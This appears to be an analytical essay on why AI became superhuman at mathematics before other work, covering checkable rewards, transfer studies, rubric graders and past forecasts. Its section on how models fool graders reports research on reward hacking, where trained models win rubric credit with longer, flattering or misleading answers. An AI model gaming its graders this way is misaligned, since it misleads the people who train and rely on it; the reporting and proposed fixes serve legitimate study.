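With real robots, failed attempts waste money and time. In an experiment that Laurente-Ticong also describes, Astra tried to stand three bottles upright with robotic arms. Each attempt cost about $164 in computing and typically took 16.6 minutes, and half of them failed. At that rate, 100,000 practice attempts would cost $16 million and keep one set of arms busy for three years. Better control software, with the same model, cut each attempt to about $13 and four minutes, which would bring the same practice down to $1.3 million and nine months. Some of the lag in physical work therefore comes from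 engineering problems that can be reduced quickly without any progress in AI.

Translation is a problem for the opposite reason, because AI does it well without an exact checker. A sentence has many good translations, and two careful translators will often disagree about which is best. Models learned to translate mostly by imitating the enormous number of existing human translations. Imitation can evidently bring AI to roughly the level of a competent person. It is less clear whether imitation can take AI much further, or what would make a translation of an ordinary text, such as a hotel review, vastly superhuman.

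People cannot predict a protein's shape unaided, and checking a prediction is slow because a laboratory may need months to determine one structure. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 avoided this delay in 2020 by training on roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had determined over decades, without intending them as training data. The method is still producing some progress. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, found a new way to predict the structure of a capsid, the protein shell that can carry a gene therapy, and accurately modelled 28 of the 34 it attempted.

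A newly designed protein has no answer key, so somebody has to make it and test it. OpenAI did this in November with designs from its general-purpose GPT-6 models, helped by specialised models that supplied sequences and chose candidates. Nature reported that about 11% of the designs bound to their targets. That rate is quite useful in a laboratory, because 20 designs with an 11% chance each give about a 90% chance that at least one works. Expensive tests like these can still be used to sort good attempts from bad ones, but they can't be run 100,000 times a day. Training on mathematics was so productive because answers could be checked that often.

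Scoring philosophical arguments is the cleanest comparison with mathematics. The arguments are text and mostly self-contained, a bad score does no harm, and nobody has to wait for a result. The obvious difference is that the scores can't be checked exactly, and the models did worse than people. This is a single task, and the right scores depend on somebody's judgement, so some of the shortfall may be a difference of taste. But it is hard to explain the shortfall by difficulties with robots, spreadsheets or the school run.

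Investment is the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because AI companies spend money where training works. It clearly has some effect of its own. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of Epoch's index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Machines can check much of the work in both fields, so differences in how the two companies trained their models are a more likely cause of the split than checkability.

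Making chatbots pleasant and sensible is a useful case for separating the effect of investment from the effect of exact checks, because AI companies have invested heavily in it for years and it has no exact check. They have paid for huge numbers of human ratings of their models' answers, and they have a strong commercial reason to succeed. The resulting chatbots are good, and more than a billion people use them. Yet when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the models were very smart but that the company had "more work ahead" on making them nice to work with.

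## Whether skill learned on checkable problems carries over

The argument's fourth premise is that skill at mathematics doesn't spread to other work enough to close the gap between them. If it spread quickly, AI's lead in mathematics would be brief. People use "transfer" for three different things that could close the gap. A model trained on mathematics may get better at tasks it never practised, which is transfer in the strict sense. Researchers may reuse training methods from mathematics on other work. And new theorems may speed up progress in other fields, even if the model that proved them can do nothing else.

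### Training on mathematics and testing on other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 publicly available models that were good at mathematics and found that most had not carried their gains over to other tasks. To find out why, they trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another learned by *supervised fine-tuning*, which means imitating worked solutions, in this case correct ones from a larger model. Their scores, in per cent, were:

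| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Coding | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Both copies of the model became far better at contest mathematics, but the one trained to imitate solutions got worse at coding and much worse at following instructions. The other, trained by reinforcement learning, did not, probably because that method reinforces things the model already writes instead of training it to write like a teacher. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's choice of words much less than imitation did.

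Planning scores rose about sixfold under both methods. A raw model, which has only learned to continue text, may fail such a test by not giving a usable answer, so part of the gain may come from learning to give one rather than from transfer. The gain in following instructions was less than one point.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran a better-controlled test of how far such gains reach. They trained copies of a smaller raw model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each and varied only the prompts and the reward. The prompts were contest mathematics or ordinary chatbot requests, among others. The reward came from an exact check of the final answer or from a *reward model*, which has learned from human preferences to predict how much people will like a response. The two chat tests below measure how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a rival's:

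| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, exact check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics training raised the coding score by 24 points, although almost none of the problems involved programming. On the two chat tests, it produced 45% and 71% of the improvement that came from training on chat directly. Training on more checkable questions doesn't seem to produce the rest of that improvement. General-Reasoner-4B, another team's model, learned from 46 times as many questions across many subjects, and its chat scores (30.3% and 65.0%) were almost the same as those of the mathematics-trained model. A second judge gave lower scores throughout but ranked the training methods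 in the same order.

Chat training improved performance in mathematics nearly as much as mathematics training did, even though it used no reference answers. Much of the gain in both directions may therefore come from a raw model learning to use abilities it already has. The leading models passed that stage long ago, so these figures probably overstate what those models would gain in other areas from further mathematics training.

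### Near, far and negative transfer

Transfer is most reliable between neighbouring subjects. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model trained to find counterexamples to false theorems also improved on a standard set of mathematics problems that it had not trained on. Its score rose from 13% to 55% after imitation learning and to 65% after reinforcement learning. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reports strong transfer among mathematics, code and science, which are common in the text that models first learn from, and minimal transfer for abstract logic, which is rarer.

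Training on one kind of problem can also make a model worse at another. According to the same survey, training only on very hard contest problems can make a model's accuracy collapse on simple programming exercises. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a statistical lower bound on accuracy to compare training on mathematics, code, database queries and general reasoning. Training on mathematics worked best and led to gains in the other three subjects, but training on database queries lowered the bound for mathematics by 4 points.

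There is less evidence about *agent* work, in which a model takes many steps by itself. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) compared four training mixtures and reports that one combining mathematics with games did best at simulated household chores and online shopping. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) studied longer tasks in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, training a large model on 1,700 coding tasks. Its scores on six outside coding tests rose by 4.7 to 20 points, though the largest gain came from a test of 20 tasks, on which the model went from solving one to solving five. All three work for Surge AI, a data vendor with an interest in showing that a small set of expert-written tasks can produce large gains.

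When the original model failed, it had often nearly finished the task. On one of the tests, its typical failed attempt passed 86% of the checks for the feature it was supposed to add. After training, the model was more likely to cover the whole specification, test its work against it and leave existing features working. Mehta and colleagues conclude that what transferred was "a way of finishing work" rather than knowledge of programming.

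Habits like these would be useful in almost any office, so they might shorten the lag in ordinary work more than extra skill at number theory would. The same group has reported that training on office work, with no programming in it, raised a coding score from 20.5% to 26.3%. That is encouraging, but a forecaster who expects the gap to close needs evidence of transfer from code to office work.

### Hilton's doubts and the general models

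Hilton thought the reasoning models of 2025 might already show some transfer, but he doubted that the specialist intuitions behind harder mathematics would carry over. A number theorist may spend years developing a feel for when a complicated sum will mostly cancel out. Only a few hundred people in the world could use that intuition, and it won't help her with unrelated decisions, such as where to open a café.

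The experiments fit this view but don't really test it. In Yin's study, mathematics training improved chat performance until it levelled off, and far more checkable data didn't raise that level. But the problems were at school-contest level and the models were small. A proper test would train a strong model on research mathematics of increasing difficulty and measure its open-ended work at each stage.

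People who expect more transfer can point out that OpenAI's ten solutions in August 2026 came from an early version of Astra, a general-purpose model. thezvi quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who thought almost nobody was allowing for models going through every discipline the way they were going through mathematics. His warning is fair, because few people had expected mathematics to go so fast. But a general model learns from many kinds of data at once, so its range doesn't show that learning mathematics caused its other abilities. Astra also had a record score in mathematics without ranking first in software engineering.

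One reader of *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* made the stronger claim that a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer. The claim rests on a result called the Curry–Howard correspondence, under which certain proofs are also programs. For example, a constructive proof that every list of numbers can be put in order contains a method for sorting a list. The argument works when somebody has already stated exactly what the program must do. But working that out is a large part of most programmers' jobs, and a correct program can still be far too slow to use.

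### Checkers for work without exact answers

AI companies don't need skill to carry over from checkable problems if they can train models on open-ended work directly, and some of the methods for doing so came from research on mathematics. Yin and colleagues trace one popular form of reinforcement learning, which compares each attempt with the average of its group, to a 2024 paper on a model called DeepSeekMath. Researchers now use it to train models to write stories and answer medical questions. Hilton called such benefits "research pay-offs" and thought that they and the tractability of mathematics were probably the main reason AI companies had given mathematics priority.

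Exact checkers are harder to reuse, so researchers have built several substitutes. The simplest handles questions whose known answer can be worded in many ways. A small model compares the response with the reference answer. In Yin's experiments, it gave 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 if it found no final answer. This extends training to subjects such as economics and history, but only to questions that somebody has already answered.

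Software can inspect the result of a computer task. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a system that writes both the tasks and their checkers. Each checker has to reject the computer's starting state and accept a correctly finished one. If the task is to rename a file, the checker must fail the untouched folder and pass the folder with the new name. A second stage looks for checkers that meet this condition but don't match the instruction, such as one that would also pass if the agent had deleted everything else in the folder.

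Advice and essays usually need a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that a model applies to each answer. The score is

(weights of good features present + weights of bad features absent) / (total of all weights)

Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for saying when to call a doctor, 3 for a dose based on the child's weight, and 2 for not recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. An answer that leaves out the dose but gets the rest right scores 7/10.

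A model can also judge answers by choosing the better of two, which is often easier than scoring either one. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, combined such comparisons with a rubric to teach a small model to write fiction. A frozen copy of the model compared its stories in pairs, at first on a single criterion. Every 100 training steps, the researchers added another criterion and gave it half the total weight, so the training target kept changing. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time, and the model was still improving after 1,000 steps. With a fixed rubric, progress stalled within a few hundred steps.

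The method needed no human ratings or stronger teacher, so it is easy to repeat in other fields. It also raised scores on the full set of HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, by 14.6%. The fiction result is more convincing because people judged it, whereas HealthBench uses rubrics, and a model can learn to score higher on a rubric while its answers get worse.

### How models fool these graders

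In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions using either a weak grader or a strong one, then had three leading models recheck the results. With the weak grader, all three rejected 39% of the newly earned credits for medical answers early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

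Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, credited claims that an answer implied but never stated, and accepted text that was on topic but didn't make the required point.

The rubrics were incomplete, so even a perfect grader wouldn't have solved the whole problem. The three leading models preferred the medical answers of the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something. Rubric writers can fairly easily list what a good answer should contain, but they can't list every way it might mislead.

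*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias, and random noise. The bias includes higher scores for long answers, flattery, and answers that claim to be correct. Averaging several scores reduces the noise but not a bias they share, so training may raise the score by increasing the bias instead of the quality.

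Researchers have found some fairly simple fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on one set of tricks. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to correct faulty rubrics before training starts. Strong graders also help, though they cost much more to run.

These graders are improving, but they are still much less reliable than exact checking. In Mahmoud's study, even the strong grader kept awarding credits that all three leading models rejected, whereas a sound proof checker gives no credit to invalid proofs. Motwani and colleagues, citing other work, write that the performance gap between open-ended and checkable tasks has widened as companies have scaled up reinforcement learning. Better graders could shorten the lag, probably by more than transfer from mathematics will, because they let a company train on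 the work it wants done.

### What the new theorems changed in practice

Matrix multiplication looks like the ideal case for theorems speeding up other fields, since training and running AI models is largely multiplying grids of numbers. The school method takes about *n*³ operations to multiply two grids with *n* rows and columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81, and by 2024 other researchers had reached 2.371, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). OpenAI's October release lowered it to 2.25. On 24 November the company published a proof that no method can go lower, as Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*.

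None of this has made computers faster. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* notes that ChatGPT won't speed up, and in October thezvi quoted a summary saying that nobody had yet found a case where the new method was quicker in practice. The exponent describes only how the work grows with the size of the grid. If the new method takes *C* × *n*^2.25 operations, it takes fewer than the school method only when *n*^0.75 is greater than *C*. For a grid with 10,000 rows, *n*^0.75 is 1,000, so the school method takes fewer operations if *C* is more than 1,000, and *C* is usually enormous in methods of this kind.

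Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed almost immediately that an intermediate step in the proof settles a separate question about computer circuits. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* explains that a circuit that checks a list for duplicates must grow faster than the list does. Researchers had been stuck on bounds of this kind since the early 1970s, and OpenAI had not announced this one.

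Hilton expected cryptography to be among the fields that superhuman mathematics would affect most. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. The papers are based on work by an unreleased Claude model. Two American cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattice problems that are supposed to be too hard even for quantum computers. One paper gives a quantum method that solves some of these problems faster than any earlier method, once they are large enough.

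The attack is slower than existing ones at the sizes people use. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), a panel of 21 researchers estimated that breaking today's encryption this way would take a number of operations with at least 302 digits. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need more than 10²⁷⁵ years. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* that a mathematical breakthrough isn't necessarily a cryptographic break.

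The papers have mostly changed how people plan. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency kept its timetable for moving to quantum-resistant encryption by 2035. But the panel urged the American standards agency to prioritize a wider variety of designs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* quotes the panel's advice to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. Anthropic became less confident in the long-term future of the kind of lattice behind the two standards, and more confident in a less efficient kind, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). That preparation could prove valuable if somebody later improves the attack.

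Both results are only weeks old, and large effects may come from outside existing problems. A reader of Hilton's post suggested that cheap mathematics could create new uses for it. Some industries may build and test prototypes only because hiring a mathematician for ten years would cost more. If a calculation could replace a prototype that now takes six months and $50,000, a company might go through dozens in a day for about $1,000. The reader couldn't name such an industry. Its companies would need equations that describe their products accurately enough to replace physical tests, and better proofs don't supply those equations. Physics has the same limit. As Defector notes, physicists still need experiments to choose between theories that are equally consistent on paper.

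## How past forecasts of AI mathematics turned out

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the creators of Logic Theorist, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 39 years later. EQP answered Robbins's question after 38 years, though it is debatable whether that theorem was important enough to count. Machines could check results exactly in both fields, but programs had no good way to choose what to try, so both predictions were almost 30 years too optimistic.

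Most of the well-known forecasts since 2021 have been wrong in the other direction.

### The MATH benchmark

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started a contest with prize money for forecasting AI progress. One question was about MATH, a set of contest problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Three other questions covered general knowledge, video and images:

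| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Contest mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, and even that had seemed surprisingly fast to Steinhardt. They were a little unlucky, since the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed, but more effort probably would not have made their forecast accurate. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and the 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), his review of the following year,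 adds that the experts he talked to had underestimated progress too.

The best score on the MATH dataset was 94.8% by January 2025, according to *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus. The site's users gave a final forecast of 95%, but they could keep revising their answers as new scores came in, so that forecast is weak evidence of what they expected years earlier.

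### Olympiad gold by 2025

In early 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive, forecast whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an 8% chance. Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, gave at least 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano proposed scoring the forecasts in bits. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(0.16 / 0.08), or 1 bit, of credit. If it didn't, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

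In July 2025, an OpenAI model performed at gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes OpenAI's statement that the model had no tools or internet access. Christiano confirmed that he had lost his bet with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but he had also committed to a probability that implied gold was unlikely. One reader of the post about the bet had given a probability of 30%.

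Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem in any of those years, and none did. The 2025 gold-medal models all failed problem 6. AlphaProof solved problem 6 in 2024, but under Christiano's rule the hardest problem that year was a combinatorics question, which AlphaProof could not solve. He had warned that a program might win gold without solving the hardest problem if the other questions suited it.

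He admitted that he had never worked in theorem proving, that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and that few people had invested in the field. His 8% was therefore partly a forecast of how much effort AI companies would put into mathematics, and they soon put in a great deal.

Larger groups did no better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament for 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The experts put the chance of AI winning olympiad gold by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters put it at 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions settled by mid-2025. But according to its *What did forecasters get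 right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so.

After the 2022 result on the MATH benchmark, the Metaculus forecast for when AI would win an olympiad gold moved from about ten years away to seven, and AI reached gold in three. The Metaculus question also required the winning system to be open source, which may have made the forecast later. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet without this condition, which the author won.

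### Millennium problems

In August and September 2025, just after the olympiad result, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP (2025), forecast the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2030. The median was about 20% among both experts and superforecasters. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains how one of the superforecasters, Dan Mayland, reached 40%. A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced him most. Hassabis had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem.

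Hassabis's forecast was nearly right about the date but wrong about which company would get the result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result on 8 September, about 20 months after his forecast.

Mayland gave only 2% for the end of 2027 because of the question's small print. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. His 2% will therefore earn an almost perfect score, even though AI solved a problem more than a year before the deadline. The 2030 question could also resolve as "no" despite an AI solution, since the institute announced the only prize awarded before 2026 seven years after publication.

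Other crowds were less pessimistic, though none thought it likely. Traders on *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* put the chance at 31% in July 2025. That November, Metaculus users gave a 38% chance that the next Millennium Prize Problem solved would be solved by AI, on isinlor's question *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020). In mid-2026, the median forecast of the 17 people who answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, but that question requires the AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal.

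After the Navier–Stokes problem was solved, superforecasters still gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved in November.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Metaculus forecast for a proof was in the 2040s in July and around 2035 a week before Alpöge's announcement. thezvi points out that many users leave old predictions in place, so the crowd's real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It later identified its biggest mistake as not considering why anyone would ask.

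In mid-October, Tao suggested that a proof needed something beyond current AI and might come in 2050. The New Indian Express reports, more strongly, that he didn't expect one before 2050. Either way, the forecast was a striking miss, because OpenAI had already published the 7/8 theorem and Alpöge's own timeline had begun about ten days earlier.

In 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by early 2030 AI would not be regularly writing papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's top journal. AI would have to write them without human help and for about $100,000 each. Litt gave odds of three to one, which imply a 25% chance that AI would succeed. By February 2026 he expected to lose, and the October release has very probably settled the bet against him, though some of the manuscripts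 were too badly written for any journal to accept as they stood.

In an interview with Epoch AI after the 2025 olympiad, Litt gave a 15% chance that anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis within ten years. He predicted that AI would not solve any Millennium problem by itself in that time, because he thought major problems required interesting new definitions or theories, and he had not yet seen AI develop either. His prediction about the form of a proof was much more accurate. He expected it to adapt the reasoning that works for function fields, and Alpöge's proof does, although it starts from Stepanov's argument rather than André Weil's, which Litt had in mind.

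Litt also lost $200 to Matt Schwartz, who had bet him at even odds in December 2024 that somebody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026. Schwartz won about six weeks before the deadline.

### The scores

A common way to mark a forecast is the *Brier score*, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25. It can be applied to the forecasts that named a probability and have been settled:

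| Forecaster | Event | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | Yes | 0.95 |
| Christiano, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8% | Yes | 0.85 |
| Experts, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | Yes | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 16% | Yes | 0.71 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
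| Christiano, 2022 | Hardest olympiad problem by 2025 | 4% | No | 0.00 |
| Metaculus users | A Millennium problem before July 2025 | 1% | No | 0.00 |

The last row, from clearthis and Caracoa's question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, shows that low forecasts were sometimes right.

An event with an 8% chance happens about once in twelve times, so no single row proves that anyone reasoned badly. The five bad scores together are also weaker evidence than they look, because four of them are about the same medal and all five forecasters made the same mistake about how fast AI was improving at mathematics.

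### Forecasters who expected more

Hilton called vastly superhuman mathematics a serious possibility within four to eight years (2029 to 2033). He gave no probability, so the forecast has no Brier score. AI hasn't clearly met his definition, but it proved the Riemann hypothesis with Alpöge a little over a year after he wrote, so he expected progress in mathematics to be slower than it was. He predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics before other work, and that order has held so far, since AI still falls short of professionals in much ordinary work. His estimate that other work would lag by two to five years or more is untested.

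His revenue check may also have been too cautious. Tenfold growth in four years is about 78% a year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew 4.8-fold during 2025, from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion. One exceptional year doesn't refute his projection to 2033, but his argument for slow automation rested partly on it.

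L Rudolf L's scenario, from February 2025, was more accurate about dates. In it, AI easily won olympiad gold and then solved a Millennium problem in 2025 or 2026. Rudolf expected the successful method to be a huge search through possible proofs plus tricks specific to one area of mathematics, whereas OpenAI used a large team of agents. He was roughly right that the main immediate effect would be a crisis of confidence among mathematicians. But a scenario contains dozens of claims without probabilities, so readers can easily credit the correct ones and forget the rest.

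One reader of *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* offered to bet that there would be superhuman AI mathematicians by the end of 2026, at a probability of at least 50%. The reader was right about proving theorems but wrong about the rest of a mathematician's job. The reader hadn't specified which of these the bet covered, so the two sides would probably have disagreed about who won.

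An's *Forward looking* was more careful. It predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would both write and check research-level proofs in ordinary language better than the median professional mathematician, and it listed what would count as failure. One such failure would be no surge of AI proofs in 2026, or a surge of mostly bad ones. The October release easily passes that test. The prediction about checking proofs is harder to score because nobody has run a large comparison of how well models and randomly chosen mathematicians find errors.

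In *A prediction on AI and mathematics*, Lovre also expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics first, within ten years, but thought that mathematical ability would generalise so far that "superhuman everything" would follow soon after. Lovre and Hilton disagree about how soon other work would follow, but both put mathematics first, so the results of 2026 support them equally.

### Mathematics or AI in general

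In Steinhardt's contest, forecasters were too slow about mathematics by 38 percentage points and about general knowledge by 10, while they slightly overestimated progress on altered images. This suggests that they had misjudged mathematics in particular. A survey of 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025 points the other way:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
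| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for mathematics were among the most accurate here. These forecasters had advantages over the 2021 group. They were looking only a year ahead, and they could extend a recent trend, since OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Half of them also expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, an unusual view that probably kept them from guessing too low.

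People seem to predict AI's scores on a mathematics benchmark reasonably well a year ahead if those scores are already rising. They do badly at predicting whether AI can do something it has never done, such as win a gold medal or settle a famous conjecture. Forecasts about other fields have the same weakness, but mathematics has had more of these firsts.

Forecasts about open-ended work are harder to compare because few of them have a clear test. In one of the best-known forecasts, from 2016, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Almost ten years later, the number of radiologists was still growing. The forecast was too optimistic, but the mistake was only partly about the technology, because a radiologist's job includes more than reading scans.

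*Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check of one person's predictions, offers a closer comparison. The most ambitious prediction about games was that a model could turn one paragraph of instructions into either a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired existing one or a visual novel better than another favourite. AI clearly hadn't managed this by mid-year, though an easier version seemed within reach. In mathematics, the low end of the same person's range was solving the hardest problem at that summer's olympiad, which was modest given that the Riemann hypothesis was resolved by the end of the year.

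LEAP's forecasts for driverless cars will be a better test. Its experts expected the cars to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from 0.27% in late 2024. Mayland forecast 2.2% because he thought manufacturing and regulation would hold the cars back even if the technology was ready.

In March 2025, Litt joked about a person who believed that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 but that Apple wouldn't release a version of its assistant, Siri, powered by a language model until 2027. The first prediction came true. Siri did get a language model before 2027, but according to thezvi, the model is Google's and not very good.

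### Which forecasts people remember

Forecasts in general have a better record than the famous misses suggest, because people look for foolish-seeming forecasts after a surprise. If Alpöge had finished seven weeks later, Litt would have won his $200 and few people would have heard of the bet. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions, in which the probabilities generally matched how often things happened. The analysis also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, so a good average doesn't excuse the poor forecasts about AI mathematics.

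Strikingly accurate forecasts are just as misleading. In July 2026 someone posting as Myk predicted that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved on 21 November. That was one day after Alpöge's announcement and the day the Lean and Mathlib organisations endorsed the proof. But Myk also predicted that the proof would fit in a tweet, when it ran to 17 million lines, and that Gödel's theorem would be refuted the following February, which is impossible because the theorem has been proved.

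Forecasters may now be overcorrecting. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, a prediction market's probability that the P versus NP problem would be settled before 2028 rose from 5% to above 50%. thezvi called the jump an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low and had no strong opinion on the new figure. He did think the market's 16% chance of a verified solution by the end of 2026 was too high.

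## What superhuman mathematics implies for other forecasts

Someone might expect AI to take over most office work in the 2040s, and then learn that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis. How far they should move that date depends mainly on how likely the proof would have been if AI were still a long way from taking over office work.

Here is an illustrative calculation with invented numbers. Suppose you start with a 20% chance that broad automation arrives within five years. If it is that near, superhuman mathematics by now has a probability of 0.9. If it isn't, the probability is 0.3. When superhuman mathematics arrives, your forecast becomes

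(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42, or about 43%

If you accept Hilton's argument that mathematics comes early anyway, and replace the 0.3 with 0.8, the forecast becomes 0.18 / 0.82, or about 22%. The breakthrough now raises the forecast by only two points, whereas with 0.3 it more than doubled it. A breakthrough in mathematics should therefore change your mind about other work less if you already firmly believed that mathematics comes first.

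If you think Hilton is as likely to be right as wrong, averaging 0.3 and 0.8 raises the forecast to 29%. Your confidence in his argument rises further, from 50% to 66%, because the breakthrough was more likely if he was right.

A failure in mathematics would have been more informative than success, because AI that was still worse than mathematicians at proofs would be unlikely to run most offices. On Hilton's view, if AI had stalled in mathematics, the 20% would have fallen to 0.02 / 0.18, or 11%.

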